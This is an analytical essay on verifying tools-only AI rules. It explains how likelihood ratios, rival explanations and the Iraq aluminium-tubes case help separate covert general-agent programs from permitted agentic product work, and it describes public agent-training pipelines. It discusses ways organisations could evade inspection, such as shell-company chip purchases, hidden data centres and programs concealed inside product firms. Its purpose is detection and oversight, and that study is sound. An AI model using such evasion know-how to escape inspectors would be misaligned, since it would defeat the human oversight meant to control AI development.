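# Which signals separate a covert AI agent program from ordinary agentic product work

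## What has to be told apart, and what makes a signal informative

A covert agent program is an undeclared effort to build autonomous general AI agents in breach of a rule that allows only tools or narrow systems. Analysts have to distinguish it from agentic product work, which is the permitted development of products that act in several steps with software tools, such as coding assistants and systems that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. They work from signals, which are observable facts that someone offers as evidence of a covert program.

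A hypothetical organisation buys several thousand training environments within half a year. These are simulated workplaces, with tasks and a scoring method, where an AI model practises. Each rollout, or complete attempt by the model at a task, runs for a day or longer. The organisation also hires every reinforcement-learning engineer it can find. Reinforcement learning is the training method that strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

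Developers train permitted and forbidden agents in much the same way. A company that wants its coding assistant to repair a large program overnight would buy the same training environments, covering thousands of different workplaces, run the same day-long rollouts without human help, and compete for the same engineers as a company building a forbidden agent. An analyst checking for breaches of a tools-only rule would still find this suspicious, because such varied workplaces suggest a general worker rather than a specialised product, and a model that practises for a day without help is learning to do without its user. Whether these three facts are evidence of a breach depends on how often compliant companies show them too.

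### Tools-only rules and their relatives

A tools-only rule permits AI that people direct and forbids AI that acts on its own across most kinds of work. Anthony Aguirre argues for one in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He contrasts "Tool AI" with systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants to prevent only the full combination. He thinks companies already building tools should continue, but concedes that avoiding the combination is harder than one might like. The essay's web edition gives two conditions for human control: people stay centrally involved and do not delegate key decisions, and any autonomy a system has comes with guarantees that limit its scope of action. Both conditions describe how a finished system behaves in use, so a purchase order for training environments can't show whether either is met.

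Legislators have targeted superintelligence rather than agents. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on an artificial mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control", in a post reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill that he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled later that month would make companies building advanced AI open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge UN to act*. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence on 8 September 2026. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by the campaigner Andrea Miotti, describes another American draft, from his organisation ControlAI, which would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Under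 such a law, someone would have to distinguish the prohibited work from other AI development.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has worked out such limits in more detail. Its 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, with exceptions for application-specific systems such as self-driving cars.

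This rule limits training scale and research rather than autonomy, so it is not a tools-only rule, but it creates the same problem that permitted work closely resembles forbidden work. Under the definition in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up from the institute, an organisation can count as high-risk because its legitimate work resembles the restricted kind. That is a sensible way to decide where to inspect, but inspectors cannot then count the same resemblance as a finding.

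### Two rates and their ratio

The hit rate of a signal is the probability that a covert program shows it. The false-alarm rate is the probability that an organisation with no covert program shows it. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | covert program) / P(signal | no covert program)

A ratio of 1 means that the signal is uninformative. A ratio above 1 is evidence for a covert program, a ratio below 1 is evidence against one, and the distance from 1 is the signal's diagnosticity. The formula does not include how alarming the signal looks.

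A hit rate cannot exceed 1, so a signal's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its false-alarm rate. If half of all compliant companies show a signal, its ratio is at most 2, even if every covert program shows it. There is no public dataset of covert agent programs from which to measure hit rates, but measuring how often compliant companies show a signal still gives an upper limit on its likelihood ratio.

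Papers on verifying AI agreements describe many signals but give little evidence of how often each appears in covert programs and how often in ordinary product work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, review ten methods, from satellite images to financial intelligence. They discuss precedents and ways to evade the methods, and on accuracy their summary warns that no single method is foolproof. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add rough feasibility ratings and estimates of the research time that mechanisms still need. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification and list "unclear effectiveness" for each of the three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). Scher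 catalogues 28 mechanisms and orders them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits that includes effectiveness among several items. These ratings are useful, but feasibility is not a measure of diagnosticity. For example, job advertisements are easy to count, but the count may not help distinguish a covert program from ordinary product work.

The partial exception is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the measures in eight proposals and examines at what size a hidden data centre stops being visible. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs heavy cooling equipment, yet it fits into about 2,000 square metres. The paper cites a US government survey that found cooling towers on only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres. If 3% is the false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio for a cooling tower on a small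 building could be as high as 33. This derived ceiling is generous if the search also includes factories, which the survey does not cover. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary packaged air conditioning, of a kind that 43% of US commercial buildings have, so the ceiling falls to 2.3.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, but the drop fits what one would expect from the cooling equipment. All of this evidence concerns finding buildings, so it does not help with a known company that has declared its chips but whose purpose is in doubt.

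### From prior odds to posterior odds

A likelihood ratio says how far to move, and the analyst also needs a place to start. The prior odds are the odds that an organisation runs a covert program before the analyst considers the signal. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 1,000 organisations training agents run a covert program, and that 90% of covert programs and 60% of compliant organisations buy environments by the thousand. The prior odds of a covert program are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 99. Seeing purchases on that scale therefore raises the probability of a covert program from 1% to about 1.5%.

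Counting the organisations gives the same answer. Of the 10 covert programs, 9 buy the environments, as do 594 of the 990 compliant organisations. An analyst who opens a file on every buyer will have 603 files, 9 of them on covert programs.

Suppose a credible insider report surfaces from 30% of covert programs and, through grudges or misunderstandings, from 1% of compliant organisations. The likelihood ratio is 30, which gives posterior odds of 30 to 99, or a probability of 23%. Covert programs show the purchase three times as often as the insider report, but its likelihood ratio is only one-twentieth as large. Ranking the two signals by how often covert programs show them would therefore put them in the wrong order.

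### Evidence that fits every hypothesis

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which is still influential among intelligence analysts, discusses this difficulty in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Heuer uses the example of a patient with a high temperature. The temperature is good evidence that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause a fever.

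Heuer has the analyst draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then work along each row, asking how well that item fits every hypothesis. His worked example, for which he made up the evidence, is whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value because it is consistent with all the hypotheses, since he might say he will not retaliate and then do so, or the reverse. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some diagnostic value because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate than if it is not.

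Heuer warns that analysts, left to themselves, tend to start from the hypothesis they favour and collect evidence that fits it. They find plenty, but miss that most of it fits the other hypotheses equally well. In the invented organisation's file, the environments, day-long rollouts and specialist engineers all fit a covert program, but they fit a coding-assistant company just as well, so collecting more of them would not help tell the two apart. The analyst can only see this by checking the evidence against both hypotheses.

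"Consistent with" is a coarse measure, though. An observation can be consistent with two hypotheses and still be quite informative if it is ten times as probable under one as under the other. Heuer says only that evidence consistent with every hypothesis *may* lack diagnostic value, and for some cases he suggests writing in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true. With two hypotheses, those cells hold the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) points out that tests of Heuer's full eight-step procedure are few and discouraging, but the ratio of these two rates can be calculated without that procedure. Heuer also proposes noting in each cell how easily someone could conceal or fake the evidence. This matters a lot for a covert program, because an organisation that knows which signals the analyst watches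 will try to suppress them, which lowers the hit rate.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the comparison group, meaning the organisations without a covert program among which the analyst measures it. In the fever analogy, a thermometer separates the sick from the healthy very well. Similarly, buying environments by the thousand separates companies that train agents from the rest of the software industry. If only 1 in 200 of all software companies made such purchases (again an illustrative figure), the ratio against that group would be 0.9 / 0.005 = 180. An analyst who multiplied this by the earlier prior odds of 1 to 99 would get a probability of about 65%, although the same signal moved the estimate by only half a percentage point in the earlier calculation. The 65% would be wrong because the prior odds describe companies that train agents, while the false-alarm rate describes all software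 companies. An analyst may use either group so long as both numbers refer to it, and among all software companies the prior odds of a covert program would be far lower than 1 to 99.

### Adding weights instead of multiplying ratios

Logarithms make several signals easier to combine because they turn multiplication into addition. The weight of a signal is the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A weight of +1 multiplies the odds by ten, −1 divides them by ten, and 0 leaves them unchanged. Not observing a signal also has a weight, which is the base-10 logarithm of (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

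| Signal (all figures illustrative) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys environments by the thousand | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | +0.18 | −0.60 |
| Credible insider report | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | +1.48 | −0.15 |

The prior odds of 1 to 99 have a base-10 logarithm of −2.00. Adding 0.18 for the purchases and 1.48 for the insider report gives −0.34, which corresponds to odds of about 0.45 and a probability of 31%. The report accounts for nearly all of the increase.

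The last column is less intuitive. On these figures, the absence of environment purchases is more informative than their presence. If an organisation does not buy environments, the odds that it is a covert program fall by a factor of four, whereas buying them raises the odds by a factor of only one and a half. An insider report is more informative when present. Its absence is weak reassurance, since most covert programs would not produce one either. Heuer uses the Sherlock Holmes story of the dog that did not bark to show that absence can be evidence, and observes that people attend to what is reported and have to make an effort to notice what is missing.

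Adding the weights is correct only if seeing one signal does not make another more likely, both among covert programs and separately among compliant organisations. The invented organisation's three signals are far from meeting this condition. Training environments are of little use without rollouts to run in them and engineers to run them, so a company that shows one of these signals will usually show the others. If each signal had a ratio of 1.5 on its own, adding the three weights would give +0.53, a combined ratio of 3.4. But if the three always occur together, the second and third add no information, and the combined ratio is still 1.5.

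## Listing the rival explanations before judging a signal

Organisations without a covert program can show the same signal for different reasons. A company that rents a hall full of chips under another firm's name may be guarding a product launch or evading export controls, or an intelligence agency may be its customer. The borrowed name is more likely under some of these explanations than others. An analyst who considers only covert programs and ordinary product companies will base the false-alarm rate on the product companies alone, and the likelihood ratio will come out too high. Heuer's matrix can't correct this, because it compares only the hypotheses that someone has listed.

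### Two forms of covert program and four alternatives

A stand-alone covert program has its own chips, building and staff, and has to hide all of them. A hidden-inside program operates within a company that sells real products. Its chips and engineers are on the company's books, so it needs to hide only what some of them are doing.

MIRI staff discuss both forms in a post on cheating under the institute's proposed agreement, although their concern is superintelligence rather than agents. The post offers a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape even a determined effort to locate the world's AI chips, for instance because owners hid them before the agreement or pooled gaming hardware. Even the low end would supply a sizeable stand-alone program. For the hidden-inside form, the post describes a hypothetical OpenAI that only makes products, with a few American and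 Chinese auditors stationed inside to check that staff are not working on superintelligence. It cites as precedent the American rule that every nuclear power plant must have two resident government inspectors.

The post also suggests a list of approved techniques. Developers would hand over the code of every training run large enough to be monitored, and inspectors would treat an unapproved technique as evidence of forbidden research. By default, however, the list would include all major known methods. Reinforcement learning with software tools is a known method, so a covert agent program could use it and pass the check.

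Four other explanations can produce the same signals:

- Open product work: a company builds coding assistants or computer-use tools and says so.
- Commercial secrecy: a company does the same permitted work but conceals it from competitors.
- Lawful classified work: a government, or a contractor working for one, does permitted AI work that the law keeps secret.
- Chip smuggling for commercial use: an organisation breaks export law to get chips, then uses them or rents them out for ordinary AI work.

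The smuggler has committed a different offence, so it counts as a false alarm for an analyst looking for agents. Real organisations can also fit more than one description, such as a company that sells a coding assistant and has a classified contract. The calculation needs categories that don't overlap, so an analyst has to give a common combination its own category or assign it to one of the existing four.

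### Secrecy that the law requires

By May 2026 the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for American intelligence agencies, according to officials cited in *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. For comparison, Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the whole National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

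Part of the $9 billion was for infrastructure that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs a lot of electricity and specialised liquid cooling. The data centres for classified work are physically separate from commercial ones, and their networks never connect to the public internet. Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment because the work is classified. To an outside observer, this would look much like a stand-alone covert program, with a building that uses a lot of electricity and has no public customers, and companies that refuse to discuss it.

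This kind of secrecy extends well beyond the agencies' own buildings. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports on a commercial service for companies that handle secret work themselves. Public budgets don't help much either, because the Pentagon publishes only the total for its Military Intelligence Program, $30.9 billion for 2026, and keeps every other figure classified (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*). Anyone who tries to match chips to published spending in the United States will find chips with no public explanation, and most of them may be in lawful use.

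*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases its proposals on the assumption that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI on secret material. It argues that a state can learn the general features of another state's computing from outside, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing.

The reported purpose of the American chips differs from that of a covert program in one respect. The agencies want to test and run models that companies have already trained, for tasks such as finding overlooked messages among intercepted communications, whereas a covert program has to train its own agent. An outside observer may be unable to tell running from training, but an inspector with a security clearance could check. Someone would need to, because a project can be legally classified and still break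 the law. If a tools-only rule binds governments as well, a classified project to build general agents is a covert agent program.

### Where a tool ends and a general agent begins

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews 21 works on the subject, and the attributes they list differ. Even "autonomy" is defined in different ways. The review quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses the word for the capacity to act without external direction or control. A coding assistant that learned its skills through trial and error but asks permission before every change is quite autonomous by the first definition but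 hardly autonomous by the second. A tools-only rule is about human control, so it needs the second definition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on four scales, which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) has since adopted as its framework:

- Autonomy: at level 3 a system does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At level 4 it does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it when those circumstances don't hold.
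- Goal complexity: at level 4 a system breaks a complex goal into many subgoals and has to balance and order them.
- Generality: level 2 means a group of closely related tasks, level 3 several different domains, and level 4 most domains of human cognitive work.
- Efficacy: this combines how much the system can change its surroundings with the kind of surroundings, which may be simulated, reached through people, or physical.

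The paper's scales can be used to set a threshold for a tools-only rule, though the paper doesn't set one itself. As a working definition, a general agent is a system at level 4 or above on all three of autonomy, goal complexity and generality. This is close to Aguirre's proposal to prevent only the full combination, and level 3 autonomy roughly matches his condition that people keep the key decisions. Efficacy is a poor test for a hidden program, because an agent that acts only in simulated environments can't score above 3 on that scale. A very capable agent could therefore score low on efficacy until the program let it act outside simulation.

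| System | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Working line for a general agent | 4 | 4 | 4 | not used |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the four systems. None crosses the line, but the Waymo car stays below it only because it does nothing except drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was one level short on both autonomy and generality, so its successors have little room to improve before they cross it. A current coding assistant that works unattended overnight would probably reach level 4 on autonomy and goal complexity, but it would remain a tool because it works only on software.

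The car's narrowness is built in, but a coding assistant may be narrow only because the company has restricted a general model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel emphasise that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, and that adding memory or better reasoning changes the profile again.

Suppose a company sells a model as a coding assistant that can open only the customer's code and needs approval to publish anything. Its own staff run the same model with access to every company system and no approval step, so the internal version could be a general agent rather than a tool. Training runs and purchases would look the same whether or not the internal version existed, so only evidence about permissions, approvals and use could show whether it does.

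The rule may not settle this case. If it applies to models, nearly every general-purpose model is suspect, since someone could remove the restrictions. If it applies to finished systems, a company can lawfully keep a system that a single change of settings would turn into a general agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also leave open when a modified system becomes a different agent that needs a new profile. An analyst has to choose a reading before measuring anything, because the same company may belong to the comparison group on one reading and count as a covert program on the other.

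### What only a covert program should need to do

One way to find useful signals is to ask what a covert program must do that a product company need not. The obvious candidates are hiding its existence, forgoing sales of the agent, and training the agent for broader work than any product requires. A covert program will probably also use the agent internally, since it can't sell it. The table compares these four contrasts across all six explanations, using judgements rather than measurements.

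| Explanation | Hides the work | Forgoes sales | Trains beyond its products | Uses agents internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone covert program | Yes, including chips and buildings | Yes | Yes, it has no products | Likely |
| Hidden-inside covert program | Yes, but not the company | Only of the agent | Likely | Likely |
| Open product work | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Very often |
| Commercial secrecy | Yes, until launch | Until launch | Often | Very often |
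| Lawful classified work | Yes | Yes, to the public | Possible | Likely |
| Chip smuggling for commercial use | Hides the chips | No | Like other product firms | Like other product firms |

Secrecy distinguishes a covert program from open product work, but from little else. How long the secrecy lasts may be more useful. A company that hides a product from competitors normally stops when it has something to sell. If a large project is still secret after several product launches, that is some evidence against commercial secrecy as the explanation, but not against classified work.

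Forgone sales are hard to observe because the analyst needs to know that there was something to sell. Declared laboratories also hold models back. Anthropic, for example, first gave its Mythos model to only a few agencies, banks and other firms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If a program is hidden inside a company, the accounts may look normal because the company earns ordinary revenue from its other products. But forgone sales are good evidence against chip smuggling for commercial use, since commercial smugglers get the chips to earn money from them.

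Training across many domains is weak evidence of a covert agent program at any company with a general-purpose product. ChatGPT-3.5 already worked across several domains, and a company that hopes to sell to hospitals, banks and law firms has a commercial reason to train on the work of all three. Breadth is stronger evidence when the declared product is narrow. If a maker of accounting software trains a model to run laboratory equipment and negotiate contracts, product work is a poor explanation.

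Internal use alone doesn't separate the explanations either, since a company that builds a coding assistant would naturally use it. The kind of use might separate them. Engineers who review code written by the assistant are using a tool, but an agent that assigns work across departments and spends money without approval has crossed the working line. An analyst can learn how an agent is used from logs, permissions or staff, but can hardly learn it from outside the company.

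No single column separates both forms of covert program from all four alternatives, but combinations of columns do better. A secret project with no customers is unlikely to be open product work or commercial smuggling. If the secrecy also outlasts several product cycles, ordinary commercial caution becomes less likely too. Classified work is still possible, so it makes sense to ask a cleared official whether a contract exists and what it covers.

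### The ratio depends on the alternatives

When the comparison group contains several kinds of organisation, its false-alarm rate is a weighted average:

false-alarm rate = sum over the alternatives of (share of the comparison group × probability of the signal in that alternative)

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of covert programs buy chips through a shell company, which is a firm that exists mainly on paper and conceals the real buyer. So do 2% of product firms and 70% of smugglers. Against product firms alone, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. If smugglers make up a tenth of the comparison group and product firms the rest, the false-alarm rate is

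0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.088

and the ratio falls to 0.60 / 0.088, or about 6.8. Against smugglers alone it is 0.86, so the purchase is slight evidence for smuggling over a covert program. Even a few smugglers make a difference. If they are 1% of the group, the ratio is 22, and if they are half of it, 1.7.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 10 run covert programs, 99 smuggle chips and 891 are product firms. Of these, 6 covert programs, about 69 smugglers and about 18 product firms buy chips through shell companies. An organisation that buys this way therefore has a 6% probability of running a covert program and a 74% probability of being a smuggler. An analyst who left smuggling off the list but kept the same prior odds of 1 to 99 would have put the probability of a covert program at 23%, because covert programs are about 30 times as likely as product firms to buy through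 shell companies.

The hit rate also averages over the two forms of covert program. Suppose 6 of the 10 programs are stand-alone and 4 are hidden inside companies, and that 90% of the stand-alone programs use shell companies but only 15% of those inside companies do, since their companies can buy chips openly. The overall hit rate is still 60%, but the ratio is 10.2 for a stand-alone program and 1.7 for one inside a company. An analyst who finds no shell company behind a known maker of coding assistants has learned almost nothing, because 85% of programs hidden inside companies wouldn't have one.

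The next piece of evidence should separate the explanations that are still likely. In this example, that means looking for paying customers. Suppose no stand-alone program has customers, every program hidden inside a company has them through that company's products, and 80% of the smugglers and product firms that use shell companies have them. If the search finds no customers, an expected 5.4 covert programs and about 17 other organisations remain, and the probability of a covert program rises from 6% to 24%. Finding no customers therefore multiplies the odds of a covert program by 4.5, not far below the shell company's 6.8, even though it seems much less sinister.

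### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Analysts can list a rival explanation and still not test it fairly. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of an official inquiry for the president, details how this happened in the American assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion.

In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. American agencies obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. In a joint estimate of October 2002, most agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment programme.

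The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the tubes' alloy, dimensions, price and tight manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what any non-nuclear use required. The main rival explanation was conventional rockets. The army's specialists at the National Ground Intelligence Center judged that "highly unlikely" because they thought the tubes' walls were too thick and the tolerances excessive. Their reputation made the CIA more confident in its view.

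Iraq had also bought the tubes covertly. According to a book passage quoted in National Review, the Iraqi buyer claimed they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon, but United Nations sanctions prohibited Iraq from acquiring such tubes for any purpose. Iraq would have had to hide the purchase even if the tubes were for rocket casings, so the secrecy was poor evidence that they were for centrifuges.

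The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were probably for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed. Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in this rocket, and the tubes matched the rocket's dimensions exactly, including wall thickness. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had also used the alloy in rockets. The department had published the Nasser 81's measurements in August 2001, but the army centre's two main rocket analysts said they didn't know them. The price was also ordinary, since Iraq had paid at most $17.50 a tube and an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances.

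The tubes fitted a centrifuge much less well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that enriching uranium with them was possible but inefficient, and a prototype Iraq had built before 1991 had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from the tubes to make material for one weapon a year. The tolerances that had seemed suspicious were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and the tubes would have needed substantial modification.

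All the agencies did agree that the tubes *could* serve in centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, this consensus led many CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts to treat the tubes as evidence of a revived programme. But it showed only that a centrifuge programme might order such tubes. The analysts also needed to ask how much more likely a centrifuge programme was to order these particular tubes than a rocket programme was. Their exact match with an existing rocket strongly favoured rockets.

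After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, concluded that rockets best explained the purchases and found no evidence of a centrifuge built around such tubes. Sources told it that engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate. This explanation didn't fit every fact neatly. Iraq had previously made the rockets from lower-grade tubes, and shortly before the war it was accepting lower-grade tubes again while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. Analysts who require an innocent explanation to fit every fact neatly will reject many true ones.

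The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of former nuclear staff, and reports of a uranium deal that later turned out to be based on forged documents. The magnets and machines had other uses, and the Commission judged the evidence as a whole to be thin. Only the State Department's bureau dissented, calling the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment" in a passage reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment.

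The Commission considers the analysts' initial suspicion reasonable. Iraq had concealed a large nuclear programme before 1991, and American agencies had underestimated it. In Bayes' rule, that history belonged in the prior odds. But the analysts also let it determine how they interpreted each new fact, so they counted it more than once.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the army centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA took a similar view. Iraq would have said this whether it was running an honest rocket programme or hiding a centrifuge programme, so the statement had a likelihood ratio near 1. The analysts treated it as support for centrifuges, but an admission would have supported centrifuges too, and a statement and its opposite can't both raise the odds of the same conclusion.

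Deliberate disguise was still a reasonable hypothesis, and it could explain the exact match with the rocket. But copying a rocket's dimensions as cover is only one of many ways to run a centrifuge programme, so the disguise hypothesis should have received only part of the prior odds given to centrifuge programmes in general. After the war, the former head of Iraq's enrichment programme said that rockets would have been little use as cover, because Iraq had difficulty importing goods of any kind.

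The agencies could have made a simple comparison before the war. They knew that Iraq had probably copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications to see whether the tubes suited it. The CIA refused in early September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

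## What permitted agent development looks like from outside

An analyst looking for covert agent programs can learn what ordinary work looks like from the detailed accounts that several developers publish. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu publish technical reports on how they trained their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Engineers at Amazon have described the system on which they train coding agents, and a group at Ohio State University has published its method for building research agents.

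### The training loop, step by step

Every coding assistant or computer-use tool starts from a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Xiaomi trained the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) on 30 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This training needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders may well notice it, but a chatbot or a translation service needs it too. A developer can also skip it by downloading someone else's model. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs at Amazon that started from Qwen, an open-weight model.

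The developer then trains the model to imitate recorded work. The recordings, called tool-use data, list each command that a person or another model gave, what the software returned, and what came next. Xiaomi mixes recordings of coding, research, visual and general tasks into mid-training, the stage between base-model training and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also adds agent data at this stage. An outsider might see the developer buy recordings or hire people to make them, but would see nothing if the developer's own models produced them.

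A training environment for a coding task holds a copy of a software project from a past date, the programs needed to run it, a description of a fault, and tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 coding tasks for an earlier model, many of them from problems programmers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). For the newer model it also collected requests from its own employees, had agents write tasks from existing code, and added tasks from public collections and licensed vendors.

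Environments for office work take more work to build. Xiaomi has one agent plan a workplace, including its files, databases and software, and other agents fill it in. A reviewing agent then checks that names, figures and dates agree across the documents. The software is a local imitation that reproduces the real program's responses and errors, so every attempt can start from the same state. Xiaomi says this process has produced thousands of environments.

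Generating environments can be cheap. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cost at $4.10 per environment and $0.18 per task, though it calibrated its costs on a small model. At that price, 10,000 environments would cost $41,000. Realistic simulated workplaces probably cost more, but a developer that makes its own environments can build many without placing an order that outsiders would notice.

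In a rollout, the model attempts one of these tasks in a sandbox, an isolated machine where its mistakes can't damage anything else. It gives a command, reads the result, and repeats until it stops. Xiaomi takes 1,568 tasks at a time and has the model attempt each one 16 times, which makes about 25,000 rollouts. The training method compares attempts at the same task, so Xiaomi discards the attempts if all 16 succeed or all 16 fail.

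Little of this activity is visible from outside the company. Xiaomi cuts its coding sandboxes off from the network so that the model can't look up the published fix, and Amazon's current setup for coding tasks also blocks outgoing traffic. A cloud provider would see more if the developer rented sandboxes from it. Amazon's team began with a managed sandbox service, whose default limit was 1,000 simultaneous sessions, and later needed up to 1,728 rollouts at once.

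Developers then score the agent's work, relying largely on tests for code. Xiaomi also uses a model as a grader, which reads competing solutions, runs further checks and ranks the ones that passed. For office tasks, it uses lists of yes-or-no questions, some of which a program can answer while others need a model's judgement. Outsiders might notice a developer hiring experts to write or check such lists. But DeepSeek reports that it needed only a minimal set of human annotations, because its model learned to judge answers as well as produce them.

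Finally, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the new version starts on the next batch. Xiaomi's log of hardware and software failures covers 30 of these updates, or about 750,000 rollouts. DeepSeek also trains more than ten specialist models and then teaches a single model to reproduce what each does in its own field. Nobody outside sees the result until the developer releases it or someone examines the chips.

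No person approves the model's actions in the loops that Amazon and DeepSeek describe. It is therefore normal for a model to practice unattended, even if the finished product will ask its user's permission before every change.

### Why rollouts are long

A rollout gets long because the model has to gather information as it works. It reads files, runs the program, gets an error, changes something and runs the tests again. Each command and its output add to the text the model processes at the next step. Xiaomi's rollouts average about 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and its training allows up to 1 million.

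Developers publish fewer figures on tool calls. When DeepSeek tests its finished models on coding tasks, it allows up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens. These are upper limits rather than averages, and they don't cover training.

Rollouts also tend to get longer without anyone intending it. Xiaomi compared two training runs on code, one with the grader and one with test results alone. The number of turns stayed roughly stable with the grader but kept rising without it, and a growing number of rollouts in the run without it hit the length limit. Xiaomi also lowers the score of a successful solution that is much longer than other successful solutions to the same task. Rising rollout length is poor evidence that a developer wants more autonomy, since it can happen even when the developer would prefer shorter rollouts.

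These averages are well below a day of continuous work. If a model generates 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 130,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. Running the commands would add less time than that, because Amazon's sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model. At the same speed, a full day of generation would produce more than 4 million tokens, several times Xiaomi's limit. The invented organisation's day-long rollouts in the first section would be unusual by this standard if the model was really working all day.

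A rollout that starts on Monday and ends on Tuesday may have spent most of that time waiting. Xiaomi pauses unfinished rollouts once it has enough data for an update and resumes them afterwards, a technique it credits to the team behind the Kimi models at the Chinese company Moonshot. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any training job to free chips for more urgent work. An analyst should therefore ask for tokens or active hours instead of start and end times.

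### Generating text and updating weights

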